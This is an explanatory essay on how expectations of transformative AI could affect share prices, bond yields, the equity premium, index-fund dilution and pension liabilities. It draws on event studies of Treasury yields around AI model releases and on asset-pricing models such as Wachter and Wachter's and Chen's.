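A retiree's income falls by less than their pension pot does. If someone spreads a pot of 100 evenly over a thirty-year retirement at a 5% return, they can spend 6.5 a year. If the pot falls to 43 and the return rises to 13%, they can spend 5.7, which is 12% less. Over a twenty-year retirement the drop is 24%, and people who must sell soon lose the most. Someone who lives on dividends alone loses nothing, because companies pay the same dividends as before and raise them faster.

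Moving into bonds before retirement would help only if the bonds matured soon. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in ten years would lose 52% of its value if its yield rose from 5% to 13%, nearly as much as shares would lose.

Prices would also fall well before the growth arrived. Suppose everybody learns today that growth will rise to 6% in ten years. Three quarters of a share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away, so the price falls by over 40% at once. Shares then return an ordinary 5% until the boom starts, and their owner needs about 18 years to catch up. On these assumptions, the worst time to own shares is when investors first expect the boom.

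### When growth raises prices instead

Faster growth lowers share prices only if curvature is above 1. In every row of the next table, growth of 2% gives a 5% return and a price of 33 times dividends, so the four economies look the same today. They differ when growth rises to 6%.

| Curvature | Impatience | New return | New price, times dividends | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 13% | 14 | −57% |
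| 1.5 | 2% | 11% | 20 | −40% |
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 33 | none |
| 0.5 | 4% | 7% | 100 | +200% |

When curvature is low, people do not much mind being poorer now than later, so a slightly higher return keeps them saving, and the extra dividends raise share prices more than the heavier discounting lowers them. Existing shareholders get a windfall and new savers get a smaller improvement. In all four economies, though, new savings earn more than 5%, so faster growth could reduce the value of the pots people already have, but it does not threaten a 5% return assumption for money invested afterwards.

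Economists disagree about which row is realistic. According to *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, macroeconomists often set curvature above 1, while finance researchers typically set it below 1. The paper cites one estimate, based on how people choose mortgages, that implies a curvature of 10, which would make share prices fall very steeply. One sentence in the paper reverses the condition, but the mortgage example is right. The paper also cites the economist John Cochrane, who thinks that higher growth lowers share prices in practice.

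Chow and colleagues' own data suggest the opposite. They compared inflation-adjusted interest rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations for 89 countries. Each extra point of expected growth was associated with interest rates 0.2 to 1 point higher, averaging 0.53. If the curvature is 0.53, good news about growth raises share prices. Chow and colleagues do not put much weight on the exact figure, and they are right not to. Errors in measuring expected growth push such estimates toward zero, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The data also include nothing close to the 30% growth that they use to define transformative AI. With a curvature of 1 and impatience of 1%, growth of that size would put interest rates at 31%.

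Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, found that across the G7 countries since 1990, the fall in a country's interest rates was unrelated to the change in how highly investors valued its shares. They then split each fall into a part due to lower expected growth, a part due to greater uncertainty, and a remainder, which they interpret as people becoming more willing to wait. The remainder alone explained about 80% of the differences in valuation. Changes in interest rates that came from growth had almost no effect on yearly share returns, which resembles the row with a curvature of 1.

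Gormsen and Lazarus also let dividends grow λ times as fast as spending:

dividend yield = ρ + (γ − λ) × g

leaving out a term for risk. What matters is then whether curvature exceeds λ, and a rising profit share pushes λ up for as long as it lasts. It would need to be a large rise. In the first example, if the profit share doubled on the day that growth rose to 6%, a share would be worth 29 times the old dividend, still less than the original 33.

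Interest rates can also rise for reasons that don't raise dividends. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that a one-percentage-point rise of that kind lowers US share prices by about 20%. Fear of human extinction could cause such a rise, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues add the yearly risk of extinction to the rate of impatience. In the first example, a 1% yearly risk would lower the price from 33 times dividends to 25, whatever the curvature.

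### Bond yields when new AI models come out

If investors expected AI to bring a boom or extinction, long-term interest rates should already be high. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument, in January 2023, US government bonds paid about 1.6% after inflation over both ten and thirty years. They concluded that either markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong. One reader objected that traders had never assigned transformative AI a probability, so prices could not reflect one. Another replied that anyone who did think about it could then make a lot of money. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

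Event studies measure how interest rates change around particular events, so they don't depend on a view of what level rates should have. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, latest version July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries followed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

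To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If yields were unrelated to the releases, a fall this unusual would occur about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on each side, after allowing for the many bonds tested. For the 30-day window the figure is 13%, which is not strong evidence. A second test, which shifted the whole history of yields backward and forward against the release dates, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

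The result is stronger for the releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median arrival date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell clearly around the first group, where the random-date test gives 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer. The change around the second group was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios removes the statistical significance. More than half of the releases came in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily.

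The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In a simple model with a curvature of 2, each release would have lowered either expected annual growth in spending by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large, and it is hard to believe that investors reacted to better AI by cutting their annual growth forecasts by 1.5 points.

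Uncertainty could reconcile the fall in yields with hopes of growth, because people who are less sure of the future save more. Chow and colleagues' version of the saving rule includes this:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of spending growth. With a curvature of 2, news that raised expected growth from 2% to 2.5% would add a point to the interest rate. If the same news raised σ from 3.6% to 10%, it would subtract 1.7 points, and the rate would fall. But in Andrews and Farboodi's calculation, uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields.

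Other explanations depend on some people gaining more than others. In Caballero's model, wealthy owners save more of their gains. In Caleb Maresca's, safe rates fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, because the gains go to people who hold risky assets, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise before AI arrives because households compete for the wealth that will determine who controls it.

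### Open and closed models

Most of the models in that sample are closed, meaning that only their makers can run or modify them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anybody can download, and studied 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The average change over all 47 was close to zero. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall, and in several tests he could not separate the rise from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between the two groups is more robust.

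Open and closed models use similar technology, so if yields responded only to how capable AI was becoming, both kinds of release should move them in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who collects the gains, or that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest. The first idea fits the earlier example of the clerk, in which shareholders gained much less when AI suppliers competed. But he found no difference according to how good the models were or whether forecasters changed their dates for general AI, and the second finding fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's result. They report that their own findings change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models.

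The bond manager PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that the market implies for the five-year period starting five years from now. That rate had risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but it fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days of major AI model releases. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a smaller term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding longer-term bonds. It thinks workers who fear for their jobs may be saving more.

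These studies measure how investors revised their views on particular dates, and the releases they cover ended in 2025 or soon after, so they don't show that AI will lower interest rates in the long run. They also provide little evidence about shares. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in the chipmaker Nvidia. If interest rates fell by 0.1 percentage points purely because investors became more willing to wait, Gormsen and Lazarus's estimate implies that share prices would rise by 2%. Shares often move by 7% or 8% over a 60-day window for unrelated reasons, so a 2% effect would be difficult to find in 30 overlapping windows.

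### Treasuries as a bet on AI

In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron explain the fall in yields without any change in what savers require. According to PIMCO's summary, they argue that US tax revenue rises strongly with productivity while government spending does not. Good news about AI therefore makes the government better able to repay its debt, so investors accept a lower yield.

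If a government collects 18 and spends 20, and both grow by 2% a year, it never closes the gap. If AI raises growth in the economy and in taxes to 3% while spending still grows by 2%, revenue overtakes spending in about eleven years. Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds* quotes Lustig telling owners of ten-year Treasuries that they are making "a sizable bet on AI".

Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the theory that AI news made US government debt safer. Insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but its price hardly moved. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good AI news, but it did not, although AI may also have made some companies' bonds safer, which would have narrowed the gap. The theory also holds only if government spending does not rise. If automation put many people out of work, the government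 would pay more in benefits and collect less tax on wages, so news of faster automation could make its debt riskier.

Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that Treasuries are no longer a reliably safe asset and that investors now sell them when they hear bad news about the public finances. If he is right, part of the Treasury yield compensates investors for risk, so an actuary who subtracts that yield from the return on shares understates the premium that shares earn over a truly safe investment.

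### Borrowing to build data centers

AI companies' demand for capital affects interest rates more gradually than a model release does, so event studies could easily miss its effect. US companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, 27% more than in the same period of 2025. Strategist Ed Yardeni argues that investors bought AI companies' bonds so eagerly that the companies paid barely more interest than the government, and that Treasury yields rose instead (Fortune, 2026).

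Other analyses give AI a smaller role in rising Treasury yields. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists AI borrowing as one of several causes, alongside inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve and, above all, the government's own debt. It adds that yields were also rising in most other G7 countries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that large technology companies now pay more to borrow, relative to Treasuries, than they did before. Their bonds are therefore becoming a less close substitute for government debt, which weakens Yardeni's argument. AI investment is still growing, however. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), the fund manager Thomas Urano put AI capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expected it to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

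AI can therefore lower bond yields on the day a model is released and raise them over the year as companies borrow to invest. The second effect resembles the case in the first table only if the investment leads to faster growth. Otherwise, shareholders get higher interest rates without the extra dividends.

### What present prices already contain

Share prices in developed markets are close to those in the example. The Canadian actuaries put dividends and buybacks at 3.1% of the share price, so a share costs about 32 times its yearly payout. At that price, their modest growth forecast gives a 4% return, while payout growth of 2.9% a year would give 6%, so the same price is consistent with either a low return or a boom. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls this a joint test, because when an AI share looks expensive, either investors have made a mistake or the analyst has left out some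 growth or misjudged the risk.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that US shares will return less over ten years than they have in the past, and less than shares elsewhere, because it thinks share prices already include much of the extra income expected from AI. investingLive reports the bank's November 2025 estimate that AI will generate extra capital income over the next 10 to 15 years with a present value of $8 trillion, within a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The bank expects this to exceed what companies spend on AI. The Canadian actuaries and the long-run yearbook also expect shares to return less than American investors have been used to.

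The $8 trillion figure depends on the discount rate. Equal annual payments over fifteen years that are worth $8 trillion at 5% are worth only $5 trillion at 13%. If AI succeeds and interest rates rise as Chow and colleagues expect, the same profits will be worth less than investors thought when they paid for them.

Investors who have already paid for the growth could therefore lose whether or not it comes. Suppose they expect dividends to grow by 4% a year for twenty years and 2% after that, with a required return of 5% throughout. They pay 45 times dividends. If dividends grow by only 2% from the start, the price falls to 33 times dividends, a loss of about a quarter. If the 4% growth does come and the curvature is 2, the required return rises to 9% while the growth lasts, and the price falls to 25 times dividends, a loss of more than 40%. Buyers get the 5% return they expected only if growth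 comes and interest rates stay low, which is roughly the combination that bond yields have suggested on release days.

The official tests of return assumptions do not cover a large loss followed by high returns. Canada's actuaries raise or lower the average return for 75 years, and GPIF's scenarios keep share returns a fixed distance above wages. Under the first example, in which growth jumps to 6%, shares would lose 57% and then earn 13% a year, so their average return over 75 years would be almost 12%. A test based only on that average would show a very good result despite the initial loss.

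Whether a fund survived the fall would depend on how much it was paying out. A fund of 100 that pays 5 a year can do so forever at a 5% return. If its value falls to 43 and the return rises to 13%, it earns 5.6 a year, slightly more than before. A fund of 100 that pays 7 a year would have lasted 26 years without the fall, but lasts only 13 after it. Plans with many pensioners and few contributors are like the second fund.

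Norway's fund would have a different problem, because the government's guideline is to spend 3% of the fund's value each year. If its shares, 70% of the total, lost 57% and its bonds kept their value, the fund would shrink by about NOK 8,500 billion. The guideline would then allow spending of NOK 383 billion a year instead of NOK 638 billion. That cut would be unnecessary in the growth example, because companies would be paying the same dividends and raising them faster, but it would be needed if shares fell because AI had disappointed investors.

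### What interest rates do to pension liabilities

Higher interest rates also shrink the measured liabilities of corporate pension plans, by an amount that depends mainly on how far away the payments are. Suppose the average payment from the 100 large US plans that Milliman tracks is ten years away. If their discount rate rose from 6% to 8%, their liabilities would fall by 17%, or nearly $200 billion, and the plans could lose 15% of their assets without any change in their surplus. A 0.1-point fall in the rate, like those around model releases, would add about $11 billion to their liabilities.

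In the first growth example, a fixed payment due in ten years loses 52% of its present value, while shares lose 57%. A corporate plan that owed such payments and held only shares would end up nearly as well funded as before. A plan that bases pensions on final salaries would do worse if workers shared in the boom. Ten years of wage growth at 6% instead of 2% makes the final salary 47% higher, so the present value of the pension owed to a worker ten years from retirement would fall by only about 30%. If automation held wages down instead, the plan would owe less.

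The reported debts of US public plans would not change, because those plans discount at their own return assumption. If shares made up half of the 100 largest plans' assets and lost 57% of their value, the plans' assets would drop from 83.7% of liabilities to about 60%. Trustees would come under pressure to raise contributions, but they could instead raise the return assumption to match the new market. At 15% before inflation, a payment of 100 due in twenty years counts as a debt of 6, compared with 26 at 7%, so the plan would appear well funded.

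Assuming higher future returns after a fall in share prices would be correct if faster growth had caused the fall, but a serious mistake if investors' disappointment had, because future returns would then be no higher than before. Trustees cannot tell from share prices which cause was responsible. The yield on long inflation-linked government bonds is a better guide because it should rise sharply if the cause was faster growth but not if it was disappointment. However, heavy government borrowing could also raise that yield.

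## Whether shares would still pay a premium over safe bonds

The calculations so far mostly used the same interest rate for shares and bonds, but pension plans count on shares earning more. The Canadian actuaries expect shares to return 4.2%, and more than half of that, 2.2 percentage points, is the premium over government bonds.

### When the money arrives

An asset has to offer a high return if it pays off mainly when its holders are already well off, because they then have less use for the money. If it pays off when they are poor, they will accept a low return, or even an expected loss, as people do when they buy fire insurance. In the standard model,

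price = average over all outcomes of: payoff × (spending then ÷ spending now)^(−γ)

where γ is risk aversion. This version leaves out impatience.

Suppose γ is 3, and everyone's spending next year is equally likely to be 10% higher or 5% lower. A safe bond that pays 100 in both cases is worth 96 today, a return of about 4%. A share that pays 120 if spending rises and 80 if it falls also pays 100 on average, but it is worth only 92, so it returns 9% on average. An asset that pays 80 if spending rises and 120 if it falls is worth 100, so its average return is zero. The payoffs of the share and the third asset are equally volatile, and the share returns more only because it pays less when spending falls.

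The formula in the equity premium puzzle applies to the special case in which shares rise and fall with everybody's spending. Under automation, shares might do very well while many people's spending falls. Two papers from the summer of 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the premium, largely because only one allows for this possibility.

### If a boom makes everybody richer

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the amount companies are investing to estimate how large an AI boom they must be expecting. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022. The paper assumes this was just enough to replace what wore out, which at a depreciation rate of 25% a year implies that the five companies' capital was worth $620 billion.

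The paper puts their spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, partly from forecasts. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by B, the companies must build up to B × 620 and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The total bill is

620 × (1.75 × B − 0.75) = 2,452

which gives a B of about 2.7. Companies that expected a smaller gain would be losing money on these investments.

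This is an estimate of what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong. The companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win the same customers. The same calculation for each company gives a gain of 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, and the two are unlikely to both be right about a technology they share.

The model then allows for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. After that, the chance is 4% a year, which Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. They add an equity premium of 5 points to the 2.7% yield on long inflation-protected Treasuries, then subtract the S&P 500's dividend yield, which was 1.06% in May 2026. They conclude that investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A boom that multiplies output by 2.7 would produce that growth if it came about once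 every 25 years.

The 4% yearly chance is probably too high because the calculation leaves out share buybacks. If American companies' total payout is close to the 3.1% that the Canadian actuaries use for developed markets, the same calculation gives a yearly chance just under 3%. The 5-point premium is also larger than any premium the model produces.

To calculate how booms affect returns, Wachter and Wachter assume that one representative person does all the spending and owns everything. This person's spending normally grows by about 2.5% a year. Each year there is a 3.6% chance of a disaster that cuts spending by 14%, and a 4% chance of an AI boom. How much a boom adds to spending depends on how much of the economy AI makes up by then. The table gives their results for a risk aversion of 3, with the expected return on shares added.

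| Economy | AI's share of output | Gain in spending from a boom | Safe rate | Premium | Expected return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3% | none | 3.63% | 0.39% | 4.0% |
| No more booms by 2030 ("moderate") | 8% | 5% | 3.81% | 0.42% | 4.2% |
| One more boom by 2030 | 19% | 13% | 4.00% | 0.55% | 4.6% |
| Two more booms by 2030 | 39% | 29% | 4.18% | 1.00% | 5.2% |
| AI dominates the economy | nearly 100% | 93% | 4.16% | 3.53% | 7.7% |

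The premium rises because shares pay off most when everybody is already rich. In the last row, a boom nearly doubles spending, and an extra dollar is then worth only about a seventh as much as before. Investors will not pay much today for a payoff that comes at such a time, so the return has to be high. The price of a share relative to its dividend is the same in every row because the model sets people's willingness to wait so that faster growth raises dividends and the required return equally, as in the earlier example with a curvature of 1.

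The 0.39% in the top row is far below the 4 to 6 points that shares have historically earned over safe debt. Like most models, this one understates the premium (the equity premium puzzle), and its "share" is a claim on all spending in the economy, which is less risky than a real share. The changes down the column are therefore more useful than the levels, but they also depend on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, the arrival of an AI-dominated economy raises the safe rate by almost 2 points and the premium by 1.7. At 6, it raises the safe rate by less than 0.1 and the premium by 3.6.

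Wachter and Wachter's abstract reports the 3-point rise in the premium shown in the last row. Few people now saving would retire in the economy that row describes. On average, AI makes up only about 20% of output by 2050 if there are no more booms by 2030, and 57% after two more booms. At 57%, the same formula gives a premium of about 1.6 points.

A pension fund could also wait a long time for this premium. Without a boom, shares in the AI-dominated economy return 4.0% a year, slightly less than the 4.2% on safe bonds. If the chance of a boom is 4% each year, about one generation in five would save for forty years without seeing one. Trustees who assumed a 7.7% return would be right on average, but their assumption would be far too high for that generation.

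If AI growth made US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue, Treasury yields would rise by less than the safe rate in the table. Wachter and Wachter put the difference at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. In the three scenarios for 2030, a difference of that size would cancel much or all of the rise in the safe rate, and shares would appear to earn a larger premium.

### If AI makes the typical household poorer

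In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, drops the assumption that everybody gains together. Chen divides people into AI owners, who hold private stakes in AI companies, and a typical household, whose trading sets the price of listed shares. The household cannot buy the private stakes, because founders and early investors hold them or because the companies do not exist yet.

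In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total spending then rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household spends 25% less. At a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household as in a normal year. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow, these companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

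AI shares pay off most when the household most needs money, so it will pay a lot for them. With no chance of a singularity, all shares would cost 9.5 times their yearly dividend. With a 1% chance each year, AI shares would cost 26.5 times their dividend and other shares 13.3 times.

Chen reports prices but not returns, so the middle column of the table shows returns worked out from the same numbers. The last column differs only in assuming that the household keeps 80% of its share of spending instead of half, so the singularity leaves it 20% richer.

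| Expected yearly return after inflation | No singularity | 1% chance, household 25% poorer | 1% chance, household 20% richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe debt | 12.8% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI shares | 12.8% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Other shares | 12.8% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| All shares together | 12.8% | 9.2% | 13.6% |

The model's returns are far too high, because people this risk averse need a very high return to save when they expect to be 2% richer every year. The differences between them are more informative. When the household expects to lose, AI shares earn 3.1 points a year less than safe debt and the whole market earns 1.1 points less, so the equity premium is negative. Ordinary shares also earn less than safe debt, because their dividends rise too when the household is in trouble, and the model has no recessions to make them risky. When the household expects to gain, AI shares earn 1.2 points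 more than safe debt.

So the result depends on the 25% loss, which Chen assumes rather than derives, and which already accounts for what the household earns on its shares. Larger losses give strange results. In another of Chen's examples, total spending rises tenfold but the household's spending halves, and AI shares become so valuable as insurance that no finite price is high enough. Government transfers to people who lost out would reduce the loss and therefore the price of the insurance.

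The risk of human extinction narrows the gap in valuation between AI shares and others, because AI shares are worth less as insurance against a singularity if their owners may not survive to collect. If a fifth of singularities killed everybody, AI shares would cost 20.5 times their dividend and other shares 12.0 times, so the ratio between the two multiples would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

Chen wrote the paper's outline and a set of 25 tests, and programs running on Anthropic's Claude wrote the model, proofs and text, revising them after each round of failed tests. Chen warns in a preface that the programs made minor mathematical errors and that Proposition 3 is wrong as written. The proposition, that households might choose to block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The share prices do not depend on it, and solving the pricing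 equation again with the published parameters gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

### Displacement by companies that do not exist yet

The idea behind the model appears earlier, in *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012). In that paper, innovation increases competition for existing firms and workers, which reduces the firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to later generations of innovators, and nobody can make a contract today with people who have yet to start a company or even to be born. Investors therefore cannot insure against innovation, and it becomes a risk, called displacement risk, that affects the return on every share.

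Gârleanu and colleagues use displacement risk to explain why the equity premium has been high, and Chen uses it to explain why AI shares are expensive. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different shares. Owners of established companies lose money when older workers do, so those shares must offer a high return. Shares in companies that are likely to benefit from innovation offer some protection against this risk, so investors accept a lower return on them.

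Whether an index fund would earn a premium over safe bonds depends on whether the companies it already owns would gain or lose. In Chen's example, even ordinary companies pay 20% more in dividends after the singularity, and their shares return about half a percentage point less than safe debt. If those companies instead lost customers to new, unlisted firms and their dividends fell by 20%, with everything else the same, their shares would have to return 10.8%, about half a point more than safe debt.

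Workers' losses therefore do not determine on their own whether automation shrinks the premium. If workers lose and listed companies gain, shares insure workers against automation, so they earn less. If both lose to newcomers, shares fall when workers are also losing, so they must earn more on average, though savers would still bear the losses if this happened. Gârleanu and colleagues tested this idea by comparing spending across generations of households and found support for it. Their evidence comes from ordinary past innovation, which mostly left people with jobs.

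### What AI-exposed shares have earned

Shares that benefit from AI have done very well so far. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, to measure how much people use AI. The data cover 380 trillion tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index and estimated how closely each company's share price followed it.

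They sorted companies into fifths by how closely their shares followed AI use. The top fifth then beat the bottom fifth by 0.6 percentage points a week, or over 30% a year. A general boom in technology shares explains only part of this gap, since it was still 0.35 points a week after they allowed for the returns on chipmakers' shares. It was 0.34 points when they left out the weeks in which leading AI companies released new models. The gap was only 0.1 points a week in developed markets outside the US, and in emerging markets it was too small to distinguish from zero.

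This probably means that investors were surprised by how well AI-exposed companies did and kept raising their estimates. A much less likely explanation is that investors regard the shares as risky and demand more for holding them, which would fit Wachter and Wachter's model. But 30% a year is several times the whole historical premium on shares, and no reasonable amount of risk aversion would justify it. Borri and colleagues note that their results also fit the surprise explanation, and that their sample covers only an early phase of AI use.

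The same evidence would also fit Chen's model if investors were still learning about the risk. If households went from ignoring the singularity to giving it a 1% chance each year, AI shares would rise to 2.8 times their old price and other shares to 1.4 times. AI shares would therefore double relative to other shares, which would take a little over two years at 0.6 percentage points a week. After that, they would earn 2.6 percentage points a year less than other shares. A fund that expected the last two years' gains to continue would have bought just as returns fell.

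Studies of earlier technologies suggest that shares that benefit from a new technology earn lower returns. Borri and colleagues cite Leonid Kogan and Dimitris Papanikolaou, who inferred in 2014 that investors accept lower returns on shares that gain when new equipment gets better or cheaper. Later work by Kogan, Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman attributes this to innovators not sharing their gains with other households. It took decades of data to find this pattern, so two years of returns on AI shares cannot overturn it.

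The models also differ on the safe rate. In Chen's economy, a greater chance of displacement lowers it because households want to save in case they are displaced, while in Wachter and Wachter's, booms raise it. Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around major AI model releases. This fits Chen's economy better, though their data cannot separate displacement from the other explanations.

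On Chen's parameters, a 0.1-point fall in the safe rate implies that the yearly chance of a singularity has risen by about 0.04 points, which would raise AI shares by nearly 3% relative to others. Borri and colleagues found that the most AI-exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around releases by leading developers, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. These gains are in the predicted direction and roughly the predicted size. But the two studies use different releases and windows, and a fall in yields unrelated to displacement could fit the results equally well.

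Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang scored companies by how many of their employees' tasks generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies gained about 5% relative to the least exposed. Shareholders apparently expected to keep some of what the companies would save on wages. That kind of payoff would make shares useful insurance for the employees AI might replace.

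However, exposure to AI is not always good for shareholders. Borri and colleagues linked share returns to the jobs people do in each company and industry. Shares tended to follow AI use more closely where jobs involve a lot of communication and persuasion, and less closely where they involve a lot of analysis. An analyst who holds shares in their own employer may therefore have poor protection. Another study they cite, by Tania Babina and colleagues, found that companies investing more in AI have shares that swing more with the whole market. Those shares are risky for anyone whose income rises and falls with the market, but the finding does not show how the market would behave if wages collapsed.

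### Insurance for people who live on wages

Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) mentions several sources who joked that people should invest to hedge against losing their livelihoods. Chen's model formalizes this idea, and it describes most pension members better than Wachter and Wachter's does. People who live on wages cannot expect their spending to rise in step with the output of data centers. For them, shares that soar when AI takes over jobs are less risky than they look, and a safe bond offers less protection because it pays the same whatever happens.

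But a member's own circumstances do not set the price of shares. If people who live on wages do most of the trading, they bid up the price of the insurance, and a pension fund has to accept the low returns in the middle column of the table. If wealthy people who expect to gain from AI set the price, they will want a premium for holding AI shares, as in the last column. A worker who holds those shares then gets the insurance and earns the premium as well. Chen assumes that AI owners do not trade listed shares, but the rich hold a large part of the market, so the outcome is probably somewhere between the two.

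Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that the premium should rise, because a few technology companies now drive the market and people will want safer portfolios to guard against a single "AI risk". It also says that the AI risks in a person's portfolio and career may partly offset each other. To the extent they do, shares make the person's total position safer and the premium should fall. The argument for a higher premium is stronger for a chip engineer, whose job and shares would both suffer if AI disappointed, or for a retiree with no wages to lose.

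How much protection shares give also depends on age. Suppose wages fall permanently by a quarter on the day an index fund gains 60%, roughly what the whole market would return in the year of Chen's singularity. A 40-year-old with two years' pay in the fund gains 1.2 years' pay but loses more than six in wages over the next 25 years. A 60-year-old with eight years' pay in the fund gains almost five and loses a little over one by the age of 65. The younger worker has more to lose from automation and less insurance against it, and could get more only by saving more or borrowing to invest.

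An actuary can allow for some of this without knowing which model is right. If investors have already paid extra for shares as insurance, today's dividend yield is lower, and a forecast that starts from the cash yield, like the Canadian one, includes the lower return. A forecast that adds the historical premium to today's bond yield misses it. Wachter and Wachter use the second method, adding 5 points to the Treasury yield, which would overstate returns in Chen's economy, where shares earn less than safe debt.

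## How much of the profit reaches an index fund

An index fund buys every share on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. Its investors earn what listed companies earn for their existing shareholders. Their returns can be much lower than the growth of profits across the economy, because part of that growth goes to new companies and newly issued shares, and because some of the most successful companies stay unlisted until they are very large.

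### Dilution

Suppose all the listed shares in a country are worth 100 at the start of a year and 108 at the end. If 3 of the 108 is the value of new shares that companies sold, either when they listed or later to raise money, the original shares are worth 105. The market has grown by 8%, but the original shareholders have gained 5%, plus perhaps 1.5% in dividends.

growth in value per share ≈ growth in total market value − net new issues

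Net new issues are the shares that companies sell minus the shares they buy back, and economists call their effect dilution. After forty years at these rates, people who owned the whole market at the start and spent their dividends would own 32% of it. A forecaster who left out the new issues would add 1.5% to 8% and predict 9.5% a year. A worker who saves 1 unit a year would then expect 387 units at retirement but get 176.

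William Bernstein and Robert Arnott estimated the size of this effect, which they called the "two percent dilution", in a 2003 paper. According to TEBI, they found that the total value of the US market grew 5.49 times as much as an index of its share prices between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, which implies net new issues of 2.3% a year. They also found that in seven countries that war had not devastated in the twentieth century, real GDP grew by 3.0% a year and real dividends per share by 0.7%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points.

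Later work suggests less dilution. In 2017, Philip Straehl and Roger Ibbotson counted buybacks as well as dividends and found that payouts per US share had grown about as fast as GDP per head, while total payouts had grown as fast as GDP. Dilution would then be close to population growth. The Canadian actuaries' use of GDP per head to forecast earnings growth fits this result.

Neither estimate is a safe guide to an automated economy, where growth would come from machines that somebody has to finance. Bernstein and Arnott, warning investors who were excited about internet and telecommunications companies, argued that fast technological change can make dilution worse. Like a war, it makes existing equipment worthless, and companies then have to raise money to replace it. If AI raised growth in GDP per head from 0.9% to 6%, an actuary who put 6% into the Canadian calculation would be assuming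 that companies could finance all the new machines without issuing new shares.

### Companies that stay private

Trammell and Patel point out that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are private while they expand, so only founders, early staff and private investors benefit.

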